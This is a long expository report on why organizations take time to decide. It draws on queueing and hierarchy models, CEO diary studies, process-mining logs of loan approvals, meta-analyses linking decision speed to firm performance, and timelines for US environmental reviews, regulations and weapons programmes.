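Radner's model assumes that processors never make mistakes. Schulte and Grüner gave each comparison between two projects a fixed chance of error and found that the fastest hierarchy also chose better than the two conventional ones they tested. By their formula, if each comparison has a 1% chance of error, a single manager picks the best of 1,024 projects only about 10% of the time. In the fastest hierarchy, 32 managers pick it 81% of the time, and 512 managers pick it 90% of the time. This is because a single manager may have to compare the best project with 1,023 others, any of which could wrongly displace it, while with 512 managers it goes through at most ten comparisons.

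This result is consistent with the trade-off between speed and accuracy in individuals, because each comparison takes as long as before and the time saved comes from making many comparisons at once. The result also depends on mistakes being equally likely whether two projects are nearly identical or very different. Cukrowski is less optimistic about the fast design and concludes that when managers make errors or disagree about what they are looking for, the best structure depends on the particular decision, and no single design suits every firm.

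Organizations also have a reason to keep approval chains despite the delay, because individual approvers make mistakes. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Sah and Stiglitz (1986) in which each evaluator sometimes rejects a good project or accepts a bad one. Suppose five approvers judge independently, and each accepts 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If all five must agree, the firm accepts only 59% of good projects but just 0.03% of bad ones. If any one of them can accept a project alone, the firm accepts nearly every good project but also 67% of bad ones. A firm that shortens its chain to save time therefore accepts more bad projects, so queueing time alone isn't enough to judge whether a chain is too long.

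Patacconi added another kind of waste, in which subordinates duplicate one another's work unless their manager spends time coordinating them. When delay matters more than wages, the best arrangement gives lower-level managers a larger share of this coordination. Patacconi, like Van Zandt and Radner, assumes that all managers want what is best for the organization. Garicano and Prat observe that economists have mostly studied limits on people's ability to process information separately from their conflicting goals, although some research now combines the two.

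In real organizations, departments exaggerate their needs to win resources, and managers protect their own projects. Reports written for these purposes may reach the top quickly and still mislead the people who act on them. An approver may also delay on purpose. If a finance director withholds a signature until another department gives up part of its budget, the request will wait as long as the two sides bargain, even if the director has no other requests to review.

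## Records of how firms use working time

In the queueing model, approvals can take weeks if the approvers are busy enough. Diaries and calendars record how busy people in real firms are, and some software logs also record how long each piece of work waited before anyone started it.

### Executives' diaries

The most detailed diaries are in *How CEOs Manage Time*, by the Harvard professors Porter and Nohria. They trained the assistants of 27 chief executives to record what the executive was doing in every 15-minute block, day and night, for 13 weeks. The companies had an average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. On average, the executives worked 62.5 hours a week and slept 6.9 hours a night. Sleeping much less would have made them think less clearly.

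The executives had 37 meetings a week, averaging about 73 minutes each, which took up 45 hours, or 72% of their working time. They worked alone for the other 17.5 hours, but only 18% of this time, a little over three hours a week, came in blocks of two hours or more. Reading a 90,000-word briefing at normal speed would take 6.3 hours, which is all the time an executive had in these long blocks over two weeks. The executives had scheduled three-quarters of their time in advance, so unexpected requests had to fit into the remaining quarter.

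All 27 chief executives were attending a workshop for new appointees, who may have more people to meet than those who have been in the job for years. The share of working time they spent alone ranged from 10% to 48%.

*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) covered many more executives for a shorter time. The researchers phoned 1,114 heads of manufacturing firms in six countries, or their assistants, every day for a week. Half of the firms had 300 employees or fewer. The executives worked about 50 hours a week and spent 70% of their time dealing with other people in person, by phone or by email. They spent most of the rest on travel and preparation. Emergencies took up only 4% of their time.

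An algorithm then found two patterns of activities that tended to occur together in the diaries. "Managers" visit plants more often and have more one-to-one meetings with production staff and suppliers. "Leaders" spend more time with other senior executives and in meetings that involve several departments. Among firms with the same workforce and capital, those whose chief executive was one standard deviation closer to the leader pattern had about 7% higher sales.

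Firms that later hired a leader had not been more productive beforehand, and the improvement took about three years to appear, which suggests that leaders were not simply drawn to successful firms. Bandiera and colleagues do not recommend that every executive copy the leaders, because they cannot separate what executives do from traits such as charisma, and because they estimate that most firms run by managers are just as productive. They estimate that the losses come from the 17% of firms that have the wrong type of executive for their needs.

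*Managing the Family Firm*, by Bandiera, Lemos and colleagues, found that firms performed better when their chief executives worked longer hours, though the longer hours may not be the cause. Neither study measured how quickly the firms made decisions.

### Emails, messages and interruptions

Microsoft collects data on what ordinary office workers do in its software. In 2025 it reported that the average worker receives 117 emails and 153 chat messages per working day, that 57% of meetings are calls without a calendar invitation, and that a meeting, email or notification interrupts employees every two minutes.

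According to Microsoft's notes on its methods, the last figure covers only the fifth of users who receive the most emails, chats and meeting invitations, and it counts each of these as an interruption, whether or not the person stops to look. These users receive 275 a day. The figures for the average worker's emails and messages add up to 270, nearly as many, so they may describe heavy users as well. The figure for calls without an invitation, 60% in the notes, comes from the fifth of users with the most meetings.

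Microsoft also benefits if the working day looks chaotic, because it sells AI agents and its 2025 report advises firms to hand status meetings and routine reports to them. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) does not update the counts. Its usage measures cover conversations with Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and the number of active agents, which grew 15-fold in a year.

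### The preparation behind one meeting

The consulting firm Bain & Company found that people at one large company spent 300,000 hours a year supporting the weekly meeting of its executive committee. Business Insider's *How One Weekly Meeting Could Lose You 300,000 Hours A Year* (2014) gives the breakdown:

| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Executive committee meeting | 7,000 |
| Meetings between executives and 11 unit heads | 20,000 |
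| 21 team meetings to prepare for those | 63,000 |
| 130 meetings to prepare for the team meetings | 210,000 |

For each hour that a committee member spent in the weekly meeting, there were therefore about 42 hours of preparation by other people or in other meetings. At 2,000 hours a year per person, the total is the full-time work of 150 employees. The company was one of 17 whose use of time Bain & Company analysed, and it is probably an extreme case. Bain concedes that some of the time was productive.

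The 300,000 hours measure how much staff time is used, not how long a decision takes. The 130 preparatory meetings can all take place on the same day, but the four levels have to meet in order, just as managers in Radner's model have to combine their results in successive rounds. The weekly schedule adds further delay, because a question that comes up at a random moment waits an average of three and a half days for the next meeting, and another seven days if it misses the preparation.

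### Working time and waiting time

Software that handles loan applications or factory orders usually keeps an event log, which records when each step of each case started and ended. Researchers can use these logs to compare how long people worked on each case with how long it waited.

*Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (Sai, Winter and Dijkman, 2026) describes computer simulations built from two logs of bank loan approvals. The older log covers 13,087 applications to a Dutch bank. It contains 262,200 events, or about 20 per application, according to *Process Mining-Driven Optimization of a Consumer Loan Approvals Process* (Bautista, Wangikar and Akbar). In the simulation based on this log, an application took 5.5 hours on average, of which 4.2 were waiting time.

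In the other simulation, a redesign cut a bank's average time per application from 24.0 hours to 9.2, mainly because employees at two of the steps no longer let applications pile up to be processed in batches. The staff worked no faster and were about as busy as before.

Both simulations leave out pauses caused by the calendar, some of which last several days, so real applications take far longer. *The Interplay Between High-Level Problems and The Process Instances That Give Rise To Them* (2023) analyses a log of about 31,000 loan applications. Only 24% finished in less than 10 days, while 41% took between 10 and 30 days and 35% took more than 30. Some of this delay comes from applicants, who also take time to reply. *Applying Process Mining for Loan Approvals in a Banking Institution*, by Carvallo, Henning and colleagues, therefore analyses the time an application waits for the bank's staff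 separately from the time it waits for the applicant.

Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *Why am I Waiting?*, measured waiting directly in the log of a manufacturing process, so their figures come from a factory and not from an approval chain. Work made up only 6.8% of the combined working and waiting time. They divided the waiting time by cause:

| Cause | Share of waiting time |
|---|---|
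| The person or machine was outside working hours | 57% |
| The item waited for a batch to fill up | 22% |
| The person or machine was busy with items that arrived later | 9% |
| The person or machine was busy with items that arrived earlier | 4% |
| Other causes | 8% |

In queueing theory, waiting depends on how busy people are, but the two rows for busy people and machines add up to only 13%. The method probably understates the effect of queues. If an item is third in line when the factory closes, the method counts the whole night as time outside working hours, even though the item would have been finished that afternoon if the line had been shorter. Lashkevich and colleagues also had to infer working hours from the log, and in tests on simulated data the method sometimes misclassified other delays as closing time.

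By Amdahl's law, if software did all the work instantly and every wait stayed the same, the bank in the older simulation would process an application 1.3 times as fast and the factory would finish an order only about 1.07 times as fast. In practice the gain would be larger, since faster work also shortens queues, but work would still wait overnight while the office is closed.

### Office hours and time zones

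A week has 168 hours, so an office that is open for 40 of them is open 24% of the time. If it opens from nine to five on weekdays, it closes for 16 hours on each of four nights and for 64 hours over the weekend. Something that happens at a random moment during one of these closures waits, on average, for half its length. The average wait for all events, including those that happen while the office is open, is:

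(4 × 16 × 8 + 64 × 32) / 168 = 15.2 hours

A firm can keep staff on call for emergencies, but this only helps with decisions those staff have the authority to make. Software can run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour office week, even if it works no faster than a person. But if each result needs the signature of someone who works from nine to five, the result still has to wait for the office to open.

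Some software companies have tried to avoid the nightly pause by passing unfinished work to a site in another time zone at the end of each day, a practice called "follow the sun". Three sites that work eight-hour shifts one after another cover 120 hours a week, so in principle they could finish a serial job in a third of the time one site would need. However, *"Follow the Sun" Workflow in Global Software Development* (Carmel, Espinosa and Dubinsky) reports few documented successes and describes the approach as extremely difficult to implement. IBM and Infosys were among the companies that tried it and gave up, according to *An Initial Framework for Researching Follow the Sun Software*.

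Much of the difficulty seems to come from the hand-off. A software practitioner who reviewed a book by Carmel and Espinosa in CMCrossroads' *Book Review* had never seen the method work. Whoever finishes a shift has to tell the next person everything they know about the task, and is unlikely to remember it all.

Researchers have published little on how much time hand-offs take. If each site spent one hour of its eight-hour shift taking over the work, the three sites together would be about 2.6 times as fast as one, or 2.25 times as fast if it took two hours. They would have to lose more than five hours of every shift before a single site could match them. A misunderstanding can waste that much time, because the colleague who could clear it up has gone home. Companies may also have given up this arrangement for other reasons, such as the expense of running three teams for one job.

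People's opinions of how their work went are a poor substitute for measurements. *Do Gradations of Time Zone Separation Make a Difference in Performance?* reports a laboratory experiment in which 42 pairs of people worked on a map task with working hours that overlapped fully, partly or not at all. Their impressions of how the work had gone were unrelated to objective measures. Many firms hold meetings across time zones instead of handing work from one zone to the next. In Microsoft's 2025 data, 30% of meetings included people in more than one time zone.

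### What meetings accomplish

Porter and Nohria do not regard most meeting time as wasted. Chief executives need to meet people to set a direction, gather information and win support. Those who push through changes without the agreement of their senior team and board run into resistance later. Meetings can therefore delay a decision but still help the organization act on it sooner, for example if a week of talks persuades three departments that would otherwise have stalled for a month.

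Meetings also let people catch one another's mistakes, as a chain of independent approvals does. The results of Bandiera and colleagues fit this more favourable view. The chief executives they classed as leaders spent more time in meetings that brought departments together, and their firms tended to be more productive.

Some meetings run longer than they need to out of habit. The executives in Porter and Nohria's study admitted that they could often cut one-hour meetings to 30 or even 15 minutes. AI could probably save more time by collecting the information that people now exchange in meetings. But it could not replace the consent of a finance director or a board unless the firm stopped requiring that consent.

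### Time and the quality of decisions

A calendar entry doesn't show whether a meeting prevented a serious mistake or achieved nothing. If a request sits untouched for a week, the approver may have forgotten it or may be waiting for a figure needed to decide. When someone works out the answer to a work problem on the train home, that time isn't recorded.

It is risky to decide from a log which steps to remove, because the log does not record which checks are compulsory. The software that Sai and colleagues designed looks for steps that most applications skip, but some of those steps may be legally required checks. A language model infers which checks are compulsory from the name of the step and general knowledge, so Sai and colleagues want an expert to review every proposal before a bank adopts it.

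Their simulations could not measure quality either. The bank that cut its average time from 24.0 hours to 9.2 might make equally good loans, or it might approve more people who cannot repay. To find out, the bank would have to follow the loans for years and compare defaults among similar borrowers under the old and new processes.

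## Studies of whether firms that decide faster do better

Management researchers compare how quickly different firms decide with how well the firms, or the decisions themselves, do afterwards. Most of this research concerns strategic decisions, such as whether to launch a product, buy another company or restructure. Decision speed here means how quickly a firm moves from considering such a choice to committing to it. It covers only part of decision latency, which also includes the time before anyone takes up the matter and the time the firm needs to act once it has decided.

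### Eight computer makers

*Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) studied eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. In 1984 and 1985, when the research was done, demand, competition and technology in the industry were changing so fast that information was often wrong, missing or out of date. The researchers interviewed every member of each firm's top management team about one or two major decisions, asking mainly what had happened and when. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act.

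| Firm (pseudonym) | Months to decide | Options considered | The following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | 1.5 and 1.5 | 4 and 2 | Sales up 50%, broke even |
| Forefront | 2 | 3 | Sold shares to the public |
| Zap | 3 | 4 | Sales up 50%, sold shares to the public |
| Promise | 4 | 3 | Sales up 500%, smaller losses |
| Omicron | 12 and 6 | 2 and 2 | New chief executive, sales up 50%, profitable |
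| Neutron | 12 | 2 | Bankrupt |
| Alpha | 12 | 2 | Sales down 1%, profitable |
| Presidential | 18 | 2 | Sales down 30%, still losing money |

Eisenhardt reports that decisions took an average of 2.8 months at the four fast firms and 14 months at the four slow ones. The ten durations in the table average 2.4 months for the fast firms and 12 months for the slow ones. Either way, the slow firms took about five times as long.

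Eisenhardt found that fast teams used more information and weighed more options than slow ones, contrary to what earlier writers had expected. Executives at the fast firms tracked bookings, cash, stock and engineering schedules daily or weekly, so they already knew the state of the business when a big decision came up. The slow firms relied less on current figures and more on plans and forecasts. Executives at one of them, Omicron, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

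The fast teams also compared several options at once and analysed each one quickly. When Zap needed money, it negotiated with several possible partners while preparing a bank loan and a share offering. After its preferred partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second choice. Presidential spent nine months on a single product option. When that option collapsed, it took another five months to find a replacement.

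Neither strong leaders nor an absence of conflict explained the difference in speed. Some autocratic chief executives were fast and others slow, and Alpha's chief executive took a year to decide despite working largely alone. The fast teams argued too, but if they could not agree, the chief executive decided, often together with the executive whose department it concerned. Presidential's executives waited for everyone to agree, which in practice gave each of them a veto.

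Executives at the slow firms presumably read and talked at about the same speed as those at the fast firms, so most of the fivefold gap must have come from how the teams worked. This supports the view that organizations themselves add a good deal of delay, and it means that a firm can become several times faster at deciding without faster people.

The evidence that speed improved results is much weaker, and Eisenhardt calls it "tenuous". She judged performance partly by sales and profits and partly by how the chief executives rated their own companies. Promise and Triumph were losing money when she studied them. Omicron recovered after a new chief executive sped up its decisions, but he also made several other changes. Eisenhardt derived her propositions from these eight firms, so the same firms cannot serve as an independent test.

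One or two decisions may not represent a firm's usual pace. Eisenhardt asked for typical decisions and checked them against what executives said about the firm in general. But *Pull the Plug or take the Plunge*, a 2017 study of how firms evaluate opportunities, found that firms are not necessarily fast or slow in all their decisions.

### Other industries and larger samples

In 1991, Judge and Miller examined whether Eisenhardt's findings held in other settings. Firms that considered many options at once decided faster in every setting, but the faster firms performed better only in industries that were changing quickly. A firm may lose little by taking a year to decide if its market hardly changes in that time.

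Baum and Wally (2003), in *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Firms that made strategic decisions quickly later grew faster and earned higher profits. Decision speed also helped explain why performance varied with how fast a firm's market changed, the resources available in that market, and how centralized and formal the firm was.

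Baum and Wally compared decision speed with performance in later years, so that performance cannot have caused the speed. But they measured speed using hypothetical choices. An executive who would settle an invented case in a few days may need months to settle a real one, because they have to persuade a board while other managers defend their budgets.

### A study of 117 British firms

Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, studied the quality of single decisions, which depends on fewer outside influences than a whole firm's profits. They sent questionnaires to two senior managers at each of 236 British firms and received complete answers from 117 firms, which had 50 to 489 employees. Both managers at a firm had taken part in the same recent decision. One rated how quickly the team had made it and described the firm's market, and the other rated how well the decision had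 met its aims.

Shepherd and colleagues found no significant link between decision speed alone and decision quality. Factors such as the type of decision, office politics and how thoroughly the team had gathered and analysed information together explained 25% of the variation in quality. Adding speed to the model raised this to 26%, and allowing the effect of speed to depend on market conditions raised it to 38%.

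Two conditions mattered: how quickly and unpredictably the market changed, and how plentiful its resources and opportunities were. The p-value in the table is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if no real link existed.

| Pace of change | Resources | Faster decisions were | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Plentiful | Better | below 0.001 |
| Fast | Scarce | Worse | 0.028 |
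| Slow | Plentiful | Neither clearly better nor worse | 0.078 |
| Slow | Scarce | Neither clearly better nor worse | 0.386 |

Shepherd and colleagues attribute the contrast between the first two rows to what happens after a mistake. A firm with money and other opportunities can correct a bad decision or try something else, so it gains by moving early. If resources are scarce, one wrong move may ruin a firm, and competitors soon copy whatever works. This result qualifies Judge and Miller's finding, because a rapidly changing market alone did not make speed an advantage.

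The sample of 117 firms would give only about 29 per row if divided evenly among the four rows, so the second row in particular needs confirmation from a larger sample. The measure of resources is also subjective because it relies on managers' judgments, such as whether their market was safe or whether a single mistake could ruin the company.

A 2023 follow-up, *Fast and high-quality decision-making*, again used data on 117 decisions, as well as interviews with six top managers. It attributes both speed and quality to close-knit teams that talk constantly and share what they know. This fits Eisenhardt's account of the fast computer makers. A team can gather information before a question arises and divide the work among its members, which lets it avoid some of the speed-accuracy trade-off that individuals face.

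### The 2025 meta-analysis

*Fast or Slow?* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025), the broadest meta-analysis of organizational speed, combines 239 effect sizes from 127 studies. The overall effect on firm performance was 0.21 for decision speed, 0.22 for implementation speed (how quickly firms carry out their activities), and 0.10 for response speed (how quickly they answer competitors' moves).

These figures are almost certainly correlations, because when Kolev asked other researchers for unpublished results to include, he asked for studies that reported the correlation between speed and performance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 if they rise together exactly along a straight line.

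The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. The correlation between decision speed and performance is 0.21, which squares to 0.044, so differences in decision speed account for about 4% of the differences in performance. The other 96% is associated with everything else, including products, prices, competitors and luck.

The size of the effect is easier to picture if the firms are split into a faster and a slower half, and also into a better-performing and a worse-performing half. If speed and performance both follow a bell curve, the share of faster firms that are also in the better-performing half is:

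Share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here r is the correlation and arcsin is the inverse of the sine function, in radians. With no correlation, the share would be 50%.

| Kind of speed | Correlation with performance | Variation accounted for | Faster firms in the better-performing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.21 | 4.4% | 57% |
| Implementation | 0.22 | 4.8% | 57% |
| Response | 0.10 | 1.0% | 53% |

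On the same assumption, a firm that decides faster than 84% of others would be expected to perform at about the 58th percentile. That advantage is modest, and one firm's decision speed is a weak predictor of how well it will do. But so many things affect performance that few account for much of it alone. A 57% chance of beating the typical competitor, compared with 43% for a slower firm, could be worth having if speed causes the difference and has few drawbacks.

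The percentages for decision and implementation also can't be added together, because many of the same firms may be fast at both. Speeding up one stage can slow another. For example, a firm that skips meetings may decide sooner but take longer to implement the decision, because those meetings would have won support for it.

Response speed bears most directly on the claim that rivals keep one another in check, and it has the weakest link with performance, a correlation of 0.10. That correlation measures whether firms that respond quickly to competitors tend to do better themselves, not how well their responses keep rivals in check. A response may stop a rival's move or fail to, whether it is quick or slow.

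### What changes the effect

The figure of 0.21 is an average, and Kolev and colleagues found that the effects of all three kinds of speed varied with firms' circumstances and with study design. *Organizational speed as a dynamic capability* (Dykes, Hughes-Morgan and colleagues, 2019), which shares four authors with the meta-analysis, had already described many of the conflicting results. In the studies it reviews, companies that integrated quickly after a merger performed no better on average, and those that rapidly added alliances with other firms were less profitable. The effect on profitability was weaker if a firm formed alliances at regular intervals, which gave it more chance to learn from them. For firms expanding abroad, the effect of speed depended on whether they had spare resources, much as in the British study.

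Dykes and colleagues note that getting new products to market quickly can improve performance but can also lower quality or take sales from a company's existing products. They warn of a "speed trap," in which a firm becomes so used to deciding fast that it gives too little attention to what it is deciding.

Jin's *Knowledge Problems and Entrepreneurial Strategy* (2023) includes a separate meta-analysis of both speed and thoroughness, based on 141 correlations from 55 studies of 11,454 firms in total. The overall correlation between decision speed and performance was again 0.21, but this only partly confirms the earlier result because the two meta-analyses probably share some studies. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from Jin's standard error, is about 0.09 to 0.33.

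Jin corrected for measurement error, which tends to make real relationships look weaker. For example, if managers misremember the pace of a decision, their answers will correlate less with performance than the actual pace would. The uncorrected correlations would therefore be smaller on average.

Jin then tested several explanations for the variation. Speed mattered about equally whether firms were exploring new opportunities or exploiting existing ones. In markets that changed fast but predictably, the correlation was 0.18, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. In markets whose future nobody could reasonably estimate, Jin found no statistically detectable benefit from speed. The difference between the two kinds of market was not statistically significant either, so these tests do not establish when speed helps. They are still a reason not to assume that firms should decide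 faster when the future is more uncertain.

### Does speed cause better performance?

Success may make firms decide faster. A profitable company can hire more managers, pay for advice and survive a mistake, which makes it easier to decide quickly. Baum and Wally compared decision speed with later results, so those results can't have caused the speed. But a company that is already doing well may decide quickly this year and keep growing for the next four because of the same popular product.

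Good management could also cause both fast decisions and success. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994) found, in data on 151 firms, that chief executives with greater cognitive ability and more tolerance for risk decided faster. An able executive may also hire better people and choose better products. If so, a less able executive would not get the same results just by deciding faster.

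Trouble can also speed up decisions, which would make speed look less useful than it is. Zap began looking for a partner because its forecasts showed it would run short of cash, and Triumph chose a new strategy in six weeks while it was losing money. Shepherd and colleagues ran a statistical test for reverse causation and found no sign of it. Such tests depend on variables that affect speed without directly affecting quality, and these are scarce. Shepherd and colleagues acknowledge that a study following firms over time would give stronger evidence of cause.

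Executives' ratings of their own firms may also introduce error. An executive who is proud of the company may rate it as both fast and successful, which would create a correlation even if it is neither. Shepherd and colleagues avoided this by asking different managers about speed and quality, and speed then had no significant effect of its own. But one of their three questions about speed asked whether the team had taken too long compared with rivals, and a manager who knows that a decision failed may be more likely to say yes.

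Jin's results suggest that flattering self-ratings don't fully explain the correlation with speed. The correlation was no lower in studies that used financial measures, such as return on assets, than in studies of other outcomes, such as innovation or decision effectiveness.

The hardest problem to correct may be that surveys leave out firms that have failed. Shepherd and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Forbes, which found that new firms that made fast strategic decisions were less likely to survive, and a 2002 case study by Perlow and colleagues of a firm whose ever-faster decisions ended in bankruptcy. If speed makes some firms very successful and ruins others, a survey of surviving firms will mostly include the successes.

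An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 100 fast firms, 30 fail and the other 70 earn an average return of 10%. Of 100 slow firms, 10 fail and the other 90 earn 7%. A survey of survivors would find the fast firms ahead by three percentage points. If investors lose half their money in each failure, the average returns for all the firms are:

Fast firms: (70 × 10% − 30 × 50%) / 100 = −8%

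Slow firms: (90 × 7% − 10 × 50%) / 100 = 1.3%

Surveys of surviving firms could also understate the benefits of speed, if slow firms fail more often. Neutron decided slowly and went bankrupt, and Eisenhardt's article opens with another computer maker, Gavilan, that failed after delays and indecision. To find out whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, researchers would need to record how quickly a large group of firms decides and then follow all of them, including those that close.

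### The dispute over thorough decisions

Research on thorough decision-making shows how much such results can depend on how outcomes are measured. Management researchers call a decision process comprehensive if the people involved try to find and evaluate options exhaustively. In *Method in the madness?*, Samba, Tabesh and colleagues (2021) combined earlier studies and found that more comprehensive processes were associated with better outcomes, but they concluded that the association was probably an artifact of subjective outcome measures. An executive who has spent months analysing a decision may well be inclined to judge it a success.

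Miller and McKee (2021), in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, replied that Samba and colleagues had misinterpreted some of their data and analyses. They presented new findings that cast doubt on the explanation based on subjective measures. They also disputed the conclusion that how long researchers wait before measuring the outcome makes little difference. The delay could matter a great deal, since a factory or new product may take years to pay off.

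Jin's meta-analysis gives each side some support. Thoroughness had an overall correlation of 0.34 with performance, and studies that used financial measures found correlations about 0.07 lower than the others. That difference is too small to explain the whole relationship, so Miller and McKee seem to have the stronger case on this point, although using financial measures doesn't rule out reverse causation.

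The higher figure for thoroughness (0.34, against 0.21 for speed) does not show that firms should slow down, because the confidence intervals overlap and a firm can be both fast and thorough. Eisenhardt's fast teams were thorough in some ways. They knew their current figures well and compared several options, but they did not analyse each option in depth. A single score for thoroughness would not show this difference between breadth and depth. A long process can also end in a hasty choice. Alpha's chief executive worked on one product for most of a year, and when his team rejected it shortly before a deadline, he quickly chose another that nobody had seriously analysed.

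### Differences of ten or a hundred times

All these studies compare human firms with one another. The gap between Eisenhardt's fast and slow groups was about fivefold, and the British managers rated speed on seven-point scales, which cannot show whether one firm was twice or twenty times as fast as another. A correlation of 0.21 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a competitor became ten or a hundred times faster. A decision that took Eisenhardt's fast group 2.8 months would take about eight and a half days at ten times the pace, and about 20 hours at a hundred times. The executives in her study met weekly, so a 20-hour decision could start and finish between two of their meetings.

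## How long governments take to decide and what delay costs

The slowest of the computer makers Eisenhardt studied took 18 months to make a strategic decision, and governments often take years. Governments have to publish many of the steps, so official records can show where some of the time goes. The US federal government has detailed records of environmental reviews, new regulations and weapons programmes.

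### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action, such as approving a pipeline, before they commit to it. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. It announces the study in a notice of intent, publishes a draft, revises it into a final statement and then issues a record of decision.

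The median environmental impact statement completed in 2024 took 2.2 years from notice to final version, down from 3.6 years in 2019, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews. Liscow's *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025) gives an average of more than four years. The average is well above the median because a few reviews last more than ten years.

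Most federal actions don't need a full environmental impact statement. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed about 32,000 energy-related reviews in a dataset from PermitAI, a government project to speed up permitting with AI. In 91% of them, the agency used a categorical exclusion, the simplest kind of review, which takes days or weeks.

### One review, stage by stage

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) breaks down the average time for 1,276 statements:

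| Stage | Average time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent to draft statement | 2 years 8 months | 58% |
| Draft to final statement | 1 year 5 months | 32% |
| Final statement to record of decision | 5 months | 9% |
| Total | 4 years 6 months | |

Nobody can divide these stages exactly into work and waiting, because agencies have not consistently recorded when they paused a review. But other figures give some idea of the division.

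The rules then in force required at least 45 days for public comment on a draft and at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision. These minimums add up to 75 days, less than 5% of the average total. Agencies take longer than that to answer the comments, which they do during the 17 months between the draft and the final statement.

The last stage is the clearest case of waiting, because the environmental analysis is already finished by then. Agencies could have decided after 30 days, but between 2010 and 2024 they took a median of 2.8 months and an average of 5.3. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that something other than its own regulations was delaying these decisions.

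Agencies also have to consult one another. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* (2026) measured how long this takes for large projects on a federal tracking website. The median impact statement for these projects took 41 months. Endangered-species consultations took a median of 3.5 months with the Fish and Wildlife Service and 6 months with the federal fisheries agency. A permit to fill in wetlands took 10.4 months.

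Agencies do much of this work in parallel. The average pipeline project needs 8.4 reviews and permits, and agencies work on five of them at a time. Other steps have to happen in order. The Army Corps of Engineers can't issue a wetland permit until it has identified the least damaging practicable alternative, which depends on the analysis in the impact statement. Wildlife officials can't give a formal opinion until the developer has decided what to build and where.

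Lawsuits come after all this, and Liscow puts their median length at 18 months even when the project's opponents lose. The threat of a lawsuit also lengthens the earlier stages, because agencies study and write more to protect themselves in court. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026), a review of the available evidence, attributes most of the cost to such defensive measures by agencies and developers.

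These documents take much less time to read than to produce. The median final statement has 447 pages. At 300 to 500 words a page, one person could read it in 9 to 16 hours.

### Attempts to shorten reviews

In 2023 Congress set a limit of two years for most impact statements and one year for environmental assessments, which are shorter studies. In 2025, after the Trump administration declared a national energy emergency, agencies limited assessments to 14 days and impact statements to 28 days for certain energy projects, though not for wind or solar, according to Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects*. The earlier rules allowed 45 days for comments on a draft alone, so an agency has to cut consultation as well as work faster to meet a 28-day limit.

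In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much an environmental review must cover. The Interior Department has since written its faster procedures into a final rule. E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint* quotes one observer as saying the chaos some people feared has not occurred because agencies, like developers, don't want courts to overturn their approvals. That is an early impression, and some lawsuits may take years to finish.

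In June the Environmental Protection Agency proposed "minor changes" to its own NEPA procedures (Guillén 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*). In September four senators introduced the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate 2026), which has sections on the timing of reviews and on lawsuits. Bagley expects little from time limits, because they leave agencies just as worried about losing in court. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) that the bill should also provide money to restore agencies' capacity. Queueing theory supports that argument, since adding staff to a busy office can sharply cut its delays.

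### Federal rules

Agencies write detailed regulations under laws Congress has passed. They normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then publish a final rule. Estimates of how long this takes differ widely because researchers count different rules and measure from different starting points.

The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found that rules took a median of 401 days, or 440 excluding those that agencies issued without a proposal. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules took an average of 2.4 years, and those finished in 2016 an average of 3.8 years, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. Cato is generally sceptical of regulation and Public Citizen generally favours it, so each has a reason to prefer its own answer.

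The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found longer times in smaller groups of rules. In 2009 it reported that 16 rules it studied closely had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. GAO also found that workplace safety standards between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and that the slowest took 19.

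*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) reports that White House officials typically take about two and a half months to review a rule. They usually review a significant rule twice, once as a proposal and once in its final form. A major rule, one with a large economic impact, must then wait 60 days before it takes effect. For a major rule, the two reviews, a typical 60-day comment period and this wait add up to about nine months, not counting the time to research and write the rule or answer the comments. *Predicting Regulatory Delay*, published in The Regulatory Review, found that rules from 2004 to 2014 could wait weeks or months for publication even after clearing their final review.

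Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average when the agency first consulted on whether to propose a rule at all, twice as long as rules without this step. Agencies probably add this step more often for difficult or disputed rules, so it may account for only part of the difference.

### Weapons programmes

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time from the start of a major US weapons programme to its first usable equipment at just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took an average of 11 years, and another 17 expected to need 12.4. The overall average leaves out six programmes that have not set a new delivery date, most of them because of long delays, so GAO expects it to rise.

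Most of the 12 years goes into designing, testing and building equipment rather than deciding, but early decisions still cause some of the delay. Programmes often fix their requirements years in advance and then work through development in sequence, which makes it hard to change plans when a technology fails or a new threat appears.

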